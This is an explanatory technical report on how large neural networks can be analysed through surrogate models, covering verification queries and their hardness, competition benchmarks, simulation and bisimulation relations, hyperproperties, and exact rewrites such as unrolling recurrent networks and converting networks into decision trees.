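# Analysing Large AI Systems Through Behaviour-Preserving Transformations and Surrogate Models

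## Why analyse a substitute instead of the network itself?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, its parameters, which a training procedure tunes until the function does something useful, such as recognising road signs or continuing a text. People who rely on a network may want to know how it behaves on every input it could receive, or how it arrives at an answer, but they can't answer either question directly when the network is large. They can instead build a second system that is easier to analyse, called the *surrogate*, and apply what they learn from it to the network they want to understand, called the *original*. Some surrogates compute exactly what the original computes, but many only approximate it, and then it is uncertain how much of the conclusion holds for the original.

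### Three kinds of network

In a feedforward network, numbers pass through a series of layers from input to output. Each unit (or neuron) takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant called a bias, and applies a simple function to the result. In this literature, that function is usually the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). If Vᵢ denotes the values in layer i, Wᵢ its weights and Bᵢ its biases, then a hidden layer (any layer between input and output) computes Vᵢ = ReLU(WᵢVᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ). The output layer does the same without the ReLU. Because the graph of a ReLU is a straight line on either side of zero, the graph of the whole network is made of flat pieces that meet at creases.

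A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a list of numbers, its state vector, from each step to the next. At step t it computes a new state from the current item xₜ and the old state hₜ₋₁, for instance hₜ = ReLU(Wxₜ + Uhₜ₋₁ + b), using the same W, U and b at every step. The state vector is its only record of what it has read. The loop can run for any number of steps, so the network doesn't have the fixed stack of layers that some analysis tools require.

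Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) gives a simplified description in which each block makes two additions to the vectors H. The block first computes H′ = H + Attn(H), then H′ + MLP(H′). Attention (Attn) mixes information between tokens, while the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small feedforward network, processes each token separately. After the last block, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. To generate text, it picks one of these tokens, appends it to the input and runs again.

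### The verification query

A *property* is a precise statement about behaviour, such as "for every input in this range the output stays at or below c". A *verifier* is a program that tries to prove that a property holds for all allowed inputs, or to find an input that breaks it. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) gives the standard form of a query as a triple ⟨N, P, Q⟩ of a network N, a condition P on the input and a condition Q on the output. The verifier looks for an input x for which P(x) and Q(N(x)) are both true.

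Q states the opposite of the desired property, which can be confusing. If the output should stay at or below c, then Q is y > c. A "satisfiable" answer therefore comes with a *counterexample*, an input that breaks the property. "Unsatisfiable" is the desired result, because it means that no such input exists and the property holds for every input that P allows.

With a few extra neurons, a threshold on a single output can express many properties. To express "y₂ > y₁ or y₂ > y₃", for example, Elboher and colleagues add two neurons that compute ReLU(y₂ − y₁) and ReLU(y₂ − y₃), and a final neuron that sums them. The sum is positive exactly when at least one inequality is true.

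Their paper also contains a network small enough to check by hand. It has one input x, two hidden ReLUs and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x), y = h₁ + 2h₂.

For x = 3, this gives h₁ = 3, h₂ = 0 and y = 3. Suppose y should never exceed 2 when x is between −1 and 1. Then P is −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, and Q is y > 2.

The cheap approach is to bound each neuron on its own. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, so y is at most 1 + 2 = 3. That is true, and no help, since 3 is above the threshold. The calculation has overlooked that h₁ and h₂ can never be positive together. So split into cases. If x ≥ 0, then h₂ = 0 and y = x, which is at most 1. If x ≤ 0, then h₁ = 0 and y = −2x, which is at most 2. No allowed input makes y greater than 2; the query is unsatisfiable and the property holds. (Lower the threshold to 1.5 and the answer flips, with x = −1 as a counterexample.)

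Both calculations were *sound*, meaning that neither could prove a property that is false of the network. The first was inconclusive because its bounds were too loose. Verifiers routinely trade precision against speed, since loose bounds are fast to compute, while case splitting is exact but multiplies the number of cases to check.

### Why direct checking gets stuck

The number of cases depends on how many ReLUs have inputs that can take either sign over the range in question. Each of these can double the number of cases, so 300 of them allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, roughly a 2 followed by 90 zeros. Most combinations never occur, and good verifiers use bounds to discard huge numbers of them at once. But a naive splitting rule can fail even on a very small network. In *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, Hjort and Rezine (2026) give a network with two ReLUs that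 computes the larger of x and y, for x and y between 0 and 1. The output never exceeds 1, but bounding each neuron separately gives an upper limit of 2, and a sharper method that tracks how each neuron depends on the inputs gives 1.5. Repeatedly halving the range of x does not fix this, because the output changes slope along the diagonal x = y and some piece always straddles that line. Splitting the input space once along the diagonal is enough to prove the limit of 1.

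Complexity theory gives reason to expect no general solution. Verification is NP-complete even for simple ReLU networks and simple properties. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it, but no known method is guaranteed to find one, or rule one out, in time polynomial in the network's size. Such a method would also give efficient solutions to many other problems for which none is known. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that even restricting the network to a single input number does not help much. Deciding whether the output can ever be positive is still NP-hard if the number of layers can grow.

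The same paper also bounds the computation needed for the most direct exact way to verify a network, which is to check each of its flat pieces. A network with d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n neurons per hidden layer has at most on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) pieces. Because both d and ℓ are in the exponent, this brute-force method soon becomes infeasible as a network gains inputs or layers.

Testing takes little computation and works on networks of any size, but it covers only the inputs that someone tried. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual competition for verifiers. One of its benchmarks, SoundnessBench, contains planted counterexamples that standard attacks tend to miss. One entrant, SuperSimple, searches by projected gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges an input in the direction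 that brings the output closer to a violation. It found none of the planted counterexamples, while the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, found 45 in the 60 instances. A competent, targeted search therefore missed dozens of failures. The designers made these hard to find, and those in ordinary networks may be easier, but a tester can't tell from a clean result alone whether the search missed any.

### How large a network can verifiers handle?

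The field's oldest common benchmark comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The benchmark has 45 networks, each with 300 hidden ReLUs in six layers of 50. Each network takes five numbers that describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft and returns a score for each of five turning advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. The benchmark specifies ten properties. One, for example, requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed limit when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each, which makes 186 queries.

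When researchers first posed these queries, the running times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, with a limit of 116 seconds per query, three tools settled all 186, according to Ladner and colleagues: 139 properties hold and 47 fail. The splitting problem has not gone away, though. On one ACAS Xu query, Hjort and Rezine counted 621,592 subproblems for an older tool that halves one input range at a time, against 17,532 for their own tool, which cuts along creases. (Each such cut costs more to compute, and their tool was the faster of the two on only about 12% of queries.)

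ACAS Xu networks have about 13,000 parameters each. The largest network in the 2026 competition, the image classifier VGGNet16, has 138 million, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties posed for it. Some of those properties allow only one pixel to change, while others allow small changes to the whole image. Across the main track, the same tool solved 3,164 of 3,373 queries, or 94%. However, the entrants voted on which benchmarks belonged in the main track, so this rate applies to problems that at least half of them wanted to be scored on.

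Parameter count is also a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The competition included three traffic-sign classifiers with 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters, whose weights are nearly all restricted to +1 or −1. No tool proved any property of them. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 queries, and the other nine remained unresolved.

Transformers are even harder to verify. The competition's two vision transformers have only two or three layers and 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, and their designers had simplified them to make verification easier. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 properties. Another tool, ACT, reported proving all 200, but that result deserves some suspicion. The designers had removed nearly every query with a known counterexample, so a wrong "proved" would probably go unnoticed on this benchmark, and the organisers penalised ACT ten times on other benchmarks for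 wrong or unsupported answers.

Current language models are far larger. In October 2026, Mistral released the weights of Large 4, which has a trillion parameters ("Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model", The Next Web, October 2026). It is about 7,000 times as large as VGGNet16 and about 13 million times as large as the vision transformers.

Whole-model checks on language models seem to have got no further than the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a model from 2019. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) bounds its behaviour from end to end, but only for shifts in the token vectors that cover 3 to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, which is too small a region to include even one changed word. The bounds across many layers also rest on an error estimate from sampling, multiplied by a safety factor, so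 they fall short of a proof. On the next size up, 355 million parameters, the method certified 41% of cases, while a search for violations showed that at most 91% could be certified, and a single sample took about 45 minutes. Ladner and Althoff likewise conclude that verifiers do not yet scale to a full language model, and they check one layer at a time.

Language models pose a second problem besides their size. A query needs a P and a Q, and nobody knows how to write "gives no dangerous advice" as an inequality on output numbers. The competition's only text benchmark, safeNLP, avoids this problem by checking a classifier of about 4,000 parameters that takes 30 numbers derived from a sentence as input. The query does not cover the language model that produces those numbers.

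### What can stand in for the network

How hard a query is depends partly on how the network's function is written down. Another benchmark in the competition, Relusplitter, rewrites a network into one that computes exactly the same function but on which the same property is harder to prove. PyRAT, one of the three tools with a perfect score on ACAS Xu, solved only 94 of Relusplitter's 120 queries. The hope behind exact surrogates is that other rewrites may make a query easier, also without changing the network's behaviour.

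Exact equivalence is often too hard to achieve, but a looser relation can be enough if it errs in the right direction. An *over-approximation* is a surrogate that allows every behaviour of the original and possibly more. If no behaviour it allows breaks a property, then no behaviour of the original does either. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) explain that such an argument needs a proof that the property holds for the surrogate and a separate proof that the surrogate over-approximates the original. Without the second proof, the first establishes nothing about the original. A counterexample in the surrogate is less conclusive because it may be *spurious*, breaking the property in the surrogate but not in the original. Abstraction refinement addresses this by making the surrogate more precise, step by step,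 until the answer is clear.

For systems that run over many steps, the corresponding relations are simulation, in which one system can match every step of the other, and bisimulation, in which each can match the other. Many popular surrogates come with no such relation at all. Their makers train them to imitate the original and then measure their *fidelity*, meaning how closely the two match on a stated measure and a stated set of inputs. The main surrogates differ in all these respects:

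| Surrogate | What changes | What stays the same | What the analyst then checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrolled network | One copy of a recurrent network per time step replaces the loop | The exact outputs, for sequences of the chosen length | An ordinary query on a feedforward network |
| Smaller over-approximating network | Merged neurons replace groups of similar ones | Every behaviour of the original, with others added | The same query; any counterexample needs a second look on the original |
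| Compressed or deployed copy | Coarser or fewer weights | The outputs, approximately | How far the two networks' outputs can differ |
| Finite automaton | A finite set of states replaces the state vector | The answers, on the sequences compared | Which sequences the automaton accepts, and which states it can reach |
| Decision tree | A tree of if-then tests replaces a trained controller | The choice of action, in most situations sampled | Whether the tree keeps its surroundings safe |
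| Replacement model | Sparse, more interpretable parts replace parts of a language model | Each part's output, approximately, on ordinary text | Which internal features lead to an answer |

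## What does it mean for two systems to behave the same?

Each surrogate in the table above matches its original in a different sense, and a conclusion about the surrogate carries over to the original only if that kind of match preserves it. The strictest relation in common use is *bisimulation*, in which each system can match every step of the other at every point in a run. *Simulation* requires matching in one direction only. *Trace equality* compares the sequences of steps that two systems can produce and ignores when they make their choices. For networks that return numbers, analysts often require only that the outputs be within some ε of each other on every allowed input or, weaker still, that they agree on most inputs in a sample.

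One-way simulation doesn't fit neatly into this order. If system Y simulates system X, Y can produce every sequence that X can, and possibly others. If each system simulates the other, both can produce exactly the same sequences, but this can also be true when one doesn't simulate the other.

### Systems that move in steps

A *labelled transition system* consists of a set of states, a set of actions and a set of transitions. The transition p —a→ q means that a system in state p can perform action a and move to state q. One state may have several transitions with the same action, and the description need not specify how the system chooses among them. A *trace* is a sequence of actions that the system can perform from its starting state. The sequence may stop partway through a run. Two systems are *trace equivalent* if they have the same set of traces.

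The textbook example compares two small machines. We can picture them as drinks machines, where a means taking a coin, b means serving tea and c means serving coffee.

- The late-choice machine has the transitions p₀ —a→ p₁, p₁ —b→ p₂ and p₁ —c→ p₃. After taking the coin, it can serve either drink.
- The early-choice machine has q₀ —a→ q₁, q₁ —b→ q₂, q₀ —a→ q₃ and q₃ —c→ q₄. As it takes the coin, it moves either to a state where it can serve only tea or to one where it can serve only coffee.

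Both machines have the same traces (the empty trace, a, ab and ac), so someone reading a log of past sales couldn't tell them apart. But a customer who wants tea could, because the early-choice machine sometimes takes the coin and then offers only coffee.

Differences of this kind matter for any system that interacts with its environment while it runs. In *Algebraic laws for nondeterminism and concurrency* (1985), Hennessy and Milner argued that the meaning of such a program is not naturally a function from inputs to outputs, because the program may communicate with its environment repeatedly.

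### Simulation and bisimulation

*Where simulation came from* (decomposition.al, 2025) describes a handwritten 1970 memo by the British computer scientist Robin Milner about simulation between programs. Milner noticed that programmers often store data in an awkward form to save time or memory, while still thinking about it in its natural form. His example was a program that replaces every occurrence of one character in a text, such as replacing each "o" in "foo" with "bar" to get "fbarbar". This is easy to state for strings but fiddly for arrays of characters. Milner's solution was to prove the natural version correct and show that the real program corresponds to it step by step. The natural version, which this report would call a surrogate, might exist only in the programmer's head, but the proof about it then covers the program that runs.

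The modern definition is short. Let R be a relation that pairs states of X with states of Y. R is a simulation if, for every pair (s, t) in R:

- whenever s —a→ s′, there is some t′ such that t —a→ t′ and (s′, t′) is also in R.

Y simulates X if some simulation pairs the starting state of X with that of Y. If the states have labels, such as "crashed", paired states must also have the same labels.

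To prove that one system simulates another, it is enough to list the pairs and check the condition on each, without examining whole runs, of which there may be infinitely many. Davide Sangiorgi, a former doctoral student of Milner's, considers this proof technique perhaps the most important contribution of Milner's early papers (quoted on decomposition.al).

The late-choice machine simulates the early-choice machine, because the pairs (q₀, p₀), (q₁, p₁), (q₃, p₁), (q₂, p₂) and (q₄, p₃) all pass the check. The early-choice machine does not simulate the late-choice machine. After the coin, p₁ can do both b and c, but q₁ can do only b and q₃ only c, so neither can be paired with p₁. Trace equality therefore does not imply simulation.

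In 1981 Park, in *Concurrency and Automata on Infinite Sequences*, introduced bisimulation by requiring a single relation R to work in both directions. (His paper uses "simulates" the other way round from modern usage.) The definition keeps the condition above and adds its mirror image:

- whenever t —a→ t′, there is some s′ such that s —a→ s′ and (s′, t′) is also in R.

Two systems are bisimilar if such a relation pairs their starting states. The drinks machines are not bisimilar, because one of them cannot simulate the other.

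Bisimulation requires a single relation that works in both directions, which is stricter than requiring a separate simulation each way. *The Linear Time* (van Glabbeek, 1990) gives a minimal example. A reliable machine takes a coin and then serves tea. A faulty machine can do the same, but it can also take the coin and jam. The faulty machine simulates the reliable one because it can match every move without jamming. The reliable machine also simulates the faulty one, because a jammed machine makes no further moves to match. Yet the two are not bisimilar. When the faulty machine takes the coin and jams, the reliable one can match this only by taking a coin and becoming ready to serve tea. Bisimulation then requires the jammed machine to be able to serve tea too, which it can't.

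Van Glabbeek's paper orders eleven notions of equivalence, with trace equivalence the loosest and bisimulation the strictest. Which differences between systems matter depends on where a system will run and what its user cares about, so he did not think theorists should look for the "true" equivalence.

### Properties that tell systems apart

The statement "b is possible after every a" is true of the late-choice machine and false of the early-choice one. Hennessy and Milner designed a small logic for such statements. The formula ⟨a⟩φ means that the system can perform a and reach a state where φ holds, and [a]φ means that φ holds after every possible a. Formulas can also contain "true", "not" and "or". The statement above is written [a]⟨b⟩true.

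Bisimilar states satisfy the same formulas of this logic. The converse holds if each state has only finitely many transitions for each action. Stirling proves this in *Bisimulation and Logic* by showing that the relation "satisfies the same formulas" is itself a bisimulation. Suppose s and t satisfy the same formulas, and s moves by a to s′. If t had no matching move, each state that t can reach by a would satisfy some formula that s′ does not. Joining these formulas with "or" gives a formula φ that holds after every a from t but fails at s′. So [a]φ would be true of t and false of s, which contradicts the assumption. The proof needs finitely many transitions because a formula can't be infinitely long.

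If two systems that meet this condition are not bisimilar, some formula is true of one and false of the other. We can use such a formula to explain concretely how the systems differ, as with the drinks machines.

A single formula of this logic can describe only a fixed number of steps ahead, so it can't express "the system never crashes". An extension called the modal mu-calculus can, and bisimilar states satisfy the same formulas there too. Bisimulation need not preserve facts about how a system is built. Stirling's examples are having three a-transitions, having finitely many states, and having a run that eventually cycles. For instance, a machine with a loop is bisimilar to the infinite tree of all its runs, which has no loops.

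### Which conclusions carry over

Suppose an analyst has proved a property of the surrogate. The table shows whether the property must then hold for the original.

| Relation | "No run crashes" | "Some run reaches the goal" | "After every a, b is possible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two are bisimilar | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Each simulates the other | Yes | Yes | No |
| Their traces are equal | Yes | Yes | No |
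| The surrogate simulates the original | Yes | No | No |
| The original simulates the surrogate | No | Yes | No |

(For trace equality, the answers assume that crashing and reaching the goal appear as actions in the trace.)

The fourth row describes an over-approximation. The surrogate can match every run of the original step by step, so if no surrogate run crashes, no run of the original does either. A surrogate run that reaches the goal is weaker evidence about the original, because it may be one of the extra runs that the original can't perform. A counterexample, which is a surrogate run that breaks the property, can be spurious for the same reason.

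A system can fail a requirement that something must eventually happen even when the system that simulates it meets that requirement. For example, the reliable drinks machine simulates the faulty one and serves tea in every completed run, but the faulty machine may jam before serving any. The definition of simulation does not restrict when a system can stop, so the analyst has to rule out early stops separately or record them as behaviour. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) records them by treating a run that stops as one that repeats its final state forever.

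### Properties that compare several runs

Clarkson and Schneider represent a system by the set T of its traces. A *trace property* is a set P of acceptable traces, which the system satisfies if every trace in T is also in P. If a surrogate over-approximates the original system, meaning that its traces include all of the original's, then every trace property the surrogate satisfies also holds for the original. This includes all safety properties, which forbid events that an observer could detect in finite time and nothing later could undo.

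Whether a system leaks a secret, however, often depends on more than one trace. To tell whether an output of 1 reveals anything about the secret, we need to know whether the system could also have produced 1 if the secret had been different. Clarkson and Schneider call a property of the whole set of traces a *hyperproperty*. Formally, it is a set of sets of traces, and a system satisfies it if the system's set of traces, T, is one of those sets.

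Their example is a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit h, without specifying which. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever h is, so the system satisfies the policy "the possible outputs do not depend on the secret". Removing the first two options leaves a system that always outputs h. All the new system's behaviours were possible in the original, but it reveals the secret every time.

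Engineers call this removal of options *refinement*, and they often develop programs by refining a loose specification until a computer can run it. An original is likewise a refinement of its over-approximating surrogate. An analyst who checks only the surrogate for leaks may therefore approve an original that leaks everything, because the surrogate's extra behaviours hide the leak.

Some policies on information do survive refinement. Clarkson and Schneider show that refinement is safe for exactly those hyperproperties that are *subset-closed*, meaning that if a set of traces satisfies the property, so does every subset. One example is observational determinism, which requires any two runs that look alike to an ordinary user at the start to keep looking alike. A violation is a pair of runs, and removing runs can't create a new pair. Generalised noninterference can fail under refinement because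 it requires, for any two runs, a third that combines the secret inputs of one with the public events of the other, and refinement may remove that third run. A limit on a system's average response time over all runs can also fail if refinement removes the fast runs.

Properties that a pair of runs can violate also arise for neural networks. A lender might require a credit model to give the same answer to any two applicants who differ only in sex. This requirement is subset-closed, so a proof for an over-approximation also holds for the original. However, a loose surrogate will often fail the test when the original would pass. Researchers can check such requirements by running two copies of the system side by side and verifying an ordinary safety property of the pair. Clarkson and Schneider prove that the method extends to k copies for any safety hyperproperty whose violations can each be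 exposed by at most k runs.

If the surrogate and the original have exactly the same traces, then every hyperproperty carries over, because T is the same set for both.

### Steps with probabilities

The policy in the secret-bit example concerns which outputs are possible, not how likely they are. If the looser system picked each of its three options with equal probability, its output would match the secret two times in three, so even that system would leak some information. Relations for probabilistic systems account for these probabilities. A language model that samples its next token is one such system, with the text so far as its state.

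*Probabilistic bisimulation* sorts states into groups and requires two states in the same group to have equal probabilities of moving into each group, for every action. This is very strict: if one system crashes with probability 0.001 and another with probability 0.0011, they are not bisimilar. *Bisimulation metrics* replace the yes-or-no answer with a distance. In one common version, for states that can perform the same actions, the distance d(s, t) is 1 if s and t have different labels, and otherwise

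d(s, t) = c · maxₐ W(P(s, a), P(t, a)).

Here P(s, a) is the probability distribution over next states after action a in state s. W measures the distance between two such distributions as the smallest average d over all ways of pairing up their outcomes. The discount factor c, between 0 and 1, makes differences count for less the later they appear. The distance d between two states is zero exactly when they are probabilistically bisimilar.

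Two systems can be a small distance apart and still differ greatly in the long run. Suppose one system runs forever without crashing, while another crashes with probability 0.001 at each step. With c = 0.9, the distance d between them satisfies d = 0.9 × (0.999d + 0.001), so d is about 0.009, even though the second system is certain to crash eventually. This kind of metric suits questions about the near future, and c determines how far ahead that future extends.

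### What the relations mean for a feedforward network

Most of the distinctions above disappear for deterministic systems. Park proved that two deterministic automata accept the same sequences exactly when they are bisimilar. A feedforward network is also deterministic, and it stops after returning its output. If we treat its input and output as two successive actions, the same reasoning applies, and bisimulation, simulation and trace equality all reduce to one condition, N₁(x) = N₂(x) for every allowed input x.

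A surrogate that returns a single output for each input therefore can't simulate the original and also allow extra behaviour. To do both, it has to return a range of outputs. Alternatively, the analyst can choose a relation that suits one property. For example, if the property sets an upper limit on the output, the surrogate's output only has to be at least as high as the original's for every input. Fuller relations such as simulation become useful again when a network controls something step by step in an environment that can respond in more than one way.

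If exact equality is out of reach, the networks may still be close. Xiang and Shao (2022), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks and Application to Assured Neural Network Compression*, measure the distance between two networks by their largest difference in output over a set X of inputs:

d(N₁, N₂) = sup ‖N₁(x) − N₂(x)‖, for x in X.

("Sup" is the least upper bound, here the worst case.) *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (Prabhakar, 2021) instead starts from a tolerance δ on weights and biases and derives a bound on the outputs.

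If the surrogate's outputs are always within ε of the original's, a limit on the original's output can be proved by showing that the surrogate stays below that limit by at least ε. For example, if ε is 0.1 and the surrogate's output never exceeds 1.9, the original's never exceeds 2. If the surrogate's output can reach 1.95, the original's may or may not exceed 2.

A surrogate's decision can differ from the original's even when ε is small. ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system described earlier, issues the advisory with the lowest score. Suppose a surrogate scores "clear of conflict" at 0.50 and a left turn at 0.53, so it advises "clear of conflict". If each score may be off by up to 0.02, the original's scores could be 0.52 and 0.51, and it would advise the turn. The two decisions are certain to match only if the surrogate's lowest score is more than 2ε below every other.

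Agreement on a sample of inputs does not bound how much two networks can differ. They can agree on 99% of the sampled inputs and differ by any amount on the rest, or on inputs outside the sample.

### Equal outputs and different workings

Two networks can give the same output for every input and still compute it in different ways. If a network has finitely many possible inputs, a table that lists the network's output for each one computes the same function. The table has no intermediate steps, so we can't learn anything from it about the steps inside the network.

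Prabhakar gives a less extreme example, applying the word "bisimulation" to neurons within one network. The paper groups neurons that have the same bias, the same activation function and the same total incoming weight from each group in the previous layer. Suppose two neurons in the first hidden layer always hold the same value v. One neuron in the next layer receives them with weights 1 and 3, and its neighbour receives them with weights 2 and 2. Both get 4v from the pair, and their other inputs match, so they also hold equal values. Prabhakar merges each pair into one neuron and joins the two merged neurons with a weight of 4. The smaller network computes exactly the same function. However, a researcher studying the larger network could find that one first-layer neuron contributes three times as much as the other to a neuron in the next layer, a comparison that can't be made in the smaller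 network because the two first-layer neurons are now one.

In *An Algebraic Definition of Simulation Between Programs*, Milner wanted his relation to capture something about how programs work. He grouped together programs that simulate each other and described the groups as approximations to algorithms. The groups could be read this way because the relation matched the programs' intermediate states as well as their final results. A comparison of networks can also capture something about how they work if researchers label the intermediate states with the internal values they care about and require matching states to have the same labels. However, each added label makes the relation stricter and rules out some of the simplifications that made the surrogate easier to analyse.

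## What do exact rewrites such as unrolling achieve?

An exact rewrite changes a network's form without changing its output for any allowed input. This leaves no *fidelity gap*, or difference in behaviour between surrogate and original, so proofs and counterexamples both carry over to the original. However, a verifier may not finish any sooner on the new form, because exact rewrites often remove one difficulty, such as a loop, while making the object to be checked much larger.

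### Unrolling a recurrent network

Most verifiers accept only feedforward networks, so the loop in a recurrent network has to go. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes these loops as very simple, because the input determines in advance how many times the loop will run. Unrolling relies on this. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, explain it in terms of *memory units*, each of which stores a neuron's value at one step for use in the next. (Together, the memory units hold the state vector.) The procedure is:

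1. Choose the largest number of steps, T, that the query has to cover.
2. Make T copies of the network, one per step, each with its own input and output.
3. Delete the memory units. Where a memory unit fed a neuron in one copy, connect that neuron instead to the neuron in the previous copy whose value the unit would have stored, using the same weight.

Their example has one input, one hidden neuron with a memory unit, and an output equal to the hidden value. At each step it computes hₜ = ReLU(xₜ + hₜ₋₁), starting from h₀ = 0. The inputs 0.5, 1.5, −1 and −3 give the outputs 0.5, 2, 1 and 0. Unrolled for five steps, the network becomes a chain without a loop:

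h₁ = ReLU(x₁), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ + h₁), …, h₅ = ReLU(x₅ + h₄).

Suppose every input lies between −3 and 3, and the output should stay below 16. Each step adds at most 3, so the output is at most 15 after five steps and the property holds. This proof covers only runs of up to five steps, and a sixth input can raise the output to 18. To cover sequences of any length, an analyst needs something else, such as a finite automaton extracted from the network or a bound on its memory.

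Unrolling a network with n memory units for t steps adds (t−1)·n nodes, not counting the copies of neurons that have no memory. That is four nodes in the example, but 200 memory units and 100 steps would add 19,800. Jacoby and colleagues note that real speaker-recognition systems can run for hundreds of steps. Each extra ReLU can double the number of cases, so a network 100 times as large may take far more than 100 times as long to verify.

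Researchers still unroll networks when there are only a few steps. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (2025), for instance, uses unrolling to track how a small change in the input spreads from step to step.

### Replacing the loop with a bound

Jacoby and colleagues avoid the copies by proving an *invariant*, a statement about the memory that is true at every step. In the example, let m be the stored value at the start of step t. The invariant is m ≤ 3(t−1), and the proof has two parts:

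- At step 1 the memory is 0, and so is 3(1−1).
- If m ≤ 3(t−1) at step t, the new value ReLU(x + m) is at most 3 + 3(t−1) = 3t, which is exactly the bound required at step t+1.

A verifier can check the second part on a single copy of the network. Jacoby and colleagues turn each memory unit into an ordinary input that can take any value within the bound, and add one more input for the time t. This "snapshot network" is only one neuron larger than the original, however many steps the query covers. The verifier then uses the same network to check the property. For t up to 5, the output is at most 3t, so it never reaches 16.

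The snapshot network over-approximates the original instead of rewriting it exactly, because its memory can take values that the original could never have stored at that point. A counterexample found in the snapshot network may therefore be impossible in the original.

The RnnVerify tool looks for bounds of the form α(t−1). If it can't prove a bound, it tries a looser one. If it can prove the bound but not the property, it tries a tighter one. The search is harder when a layer has several memory units, since loosening the bound on one can invalidate the proof for another. For such layers, an optimisation program proposes all the bounds together.

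Jacoby and colleagues compared RnnVerify with RNSVerify, an existing tool based on unrolling, on a small speaker-recognition network. For a query covering 180 steps, RnnVerify needed 2.5 seconds, while RNSVerify had not finished after 24 hours. They had to train this network specially, with a single hidden layer, because of technical limits in RNSVerify.

They then ran RnnVerify alone on six larger networks of about 220 neurons each. The 2,850 queries covered between 2 and 20 steps, and each asked whether changing the input numbers by at most 0.01 could make the second-ranked speaker overtake the first. Before these changes, the input was constant over time, unlike real speech. RnnVerify finished every query, with a median time of 5.4 seconds. It proved that the second-ranked speaker could not overtake the first in 1,919 queries (67%), and the other 931 were inconclusive.

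RnnVerify handles long sequences much better than large numbers of memory units. On the network with two memory units, it proved all 25 queries at every sequence length. On the network with eight in a single layer, it proved all 25 at two steps, five at three steps, and only two at each longer length.

The form of the bound is also a limitation. Suppose we change the example so that only half of the old value carries over: hₜ = ReLU(xₜ + ½hₜ₋₁). The output now always stays below 6, because 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … never reaches 6. But the memory can be 3 at step 2, so the tightest bound of the form α(t−1) is still 3(t−1). By step 20 this allows a memory of 57 and an output of 31.5. The constant bound m ≤ 6 would be far tighter and would hold for sequences of any length, since 3 + ½·6 = 6, but RnnVerify doesn't search for constant bounds. Jacoby and colleagues also found in their experiments that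 the bounds kept growing with t although the neurons' values usually did not. They concluded that the method needs more expressive invariants.

### Turning a network into a decision tree

A decision tree puts an input through a series of tests until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network has a decision tree that computes exactly the same function. This tree comes directly from the network's weights, unlike one trained to imitate the network's outputs.

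The tree tests one ReLU at a time, starting with the first layer, and branches on whether the ReLU's input is positive. This determines whether the ReLU passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero. Once all the first-layer ReLUs have been tested, the input to any second-layer ReLU is a weighted sum of the network's original inputs plus a constant, so the next test is also a linear inequality. After the last ReLU has been tested, the network's output is also a sum of this kind, and the leaf stores it.

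The small network from the verification example, y = ReLU(x) + 2ReLU(−x), unrolls into a tree with two tests, x > 0 and −x > 0. If the first is true, the leaf gives y = x. If the second is true, it gives y = −2x. They can't both be true, and both are false only at x = 0. These are essentially the cases we used earlier to prove that y never exceeds 2. An exact tree writes out a verifier's case split in advance, for the whole input space.

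It therefore has the same problem with size. In an example from *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025), the full tree for a network with hidden layers of two and three ReLUs already has 2⁵ = 32 leaves. An earlier conversion algorithm, in *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020), also produces trees that grow exponentially with the network. Monke and colleagues made the conversion faster and extended it to recurrent networks and to the convolutional networks common in image recognition, but they warn that image tasks may still be too large.

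Such trees are not easy to read either, because each test can combine all the inputs. Monke and colleagues instead use the tree to calculate how much each input contributes to the output. LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that estimate such contributions from outside the network, gave different answers, even in test cases where the correct contributions were known. Some of the disagreement may arise because "importance" can reasonably mean more than one thing.

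Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, kept the trees smaller by creating a branch only if some input can reach it. They worked on controllers, which are networks that choose an action at each step. They call the result a "soft" decision tree. Such trees can weigh several branches at once, but in their version each input follows a single path. The size of the tree grows at most polynomially with the width of the hidden layers if the numbers of inputs, outputs and layers are fixed. The exponent is roughly the number of inputs times the number of layers, much as in the limit on the number of a network's flat pieces. The method is therefore practical for a controller with two or four inputs but not for an image classifier with thousands.

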